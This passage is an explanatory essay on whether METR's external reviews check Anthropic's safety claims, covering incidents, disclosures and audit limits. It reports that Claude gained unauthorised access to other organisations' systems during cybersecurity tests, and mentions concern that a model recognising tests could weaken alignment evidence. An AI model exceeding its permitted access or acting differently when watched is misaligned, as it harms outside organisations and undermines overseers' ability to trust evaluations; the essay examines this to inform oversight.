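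Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. A month after Gyges wrote, METR sharply criticised Anthropic in the October review, although the company could have vetoed publication. This is evidence against the idea that METR's ties keep it quiet, but the objection about authority remains, since METR can't make Anthropic fix anything.

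METR has often found fault with Anthropic's arguments. In March, METR (2026) objected that a model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the evidence on its alignment. In May, it found that a report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in November it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. Yet in May, October and November, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Perhaps the risk was low each time, but readers have not yet seen whether METR would call a dangerous model dangerous.

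Anthropic's record on smaller claims is mixed. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed some relevant transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, an eleven-month one that Anthropic disclosed in the August risk report.

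In both cases Anthropic published its own failure, which is evidence of its honesty. But both cases also show that it can overlook a problem for months, and an assurance about hidden misalignment depends on the company's ability to notice such problems. The outside review also helped, since Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

Anthropic has sometimes been too quick to reassure people. Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were due to a faulty test set-up and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then backed away from the claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled this better, but replied that it had made several safety choices that cost it money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. Costly choices are better evidence of good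 intentions than words, but they are weaker evidence that the company's tests would catch a misaligned model.

A lay reader could reasonably conclude that the risk from Anthropic's July models was probably low, but reject the stronger claims that Anthropic had shown its models to be aligned or would have known if they weren't, because METR looked at the company's case and was not convinced. Neither judgement requires knowledge of machine learning. Since "low" has no number attached, someone who thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough could accept the rating and still want the company to stop.

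Suppose Ruth's assistant runs on one of those July models. She believes the risk is low because earlier versions caused no disaster that she knows of. METR has a better reason for thinking the risk is low, but it applies only to models with limited abilities. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks. When the assistant moves to a more capable model, Ruth should look for a new review. If there isn't one, she has good reason not to accept the old assurance for the new model.
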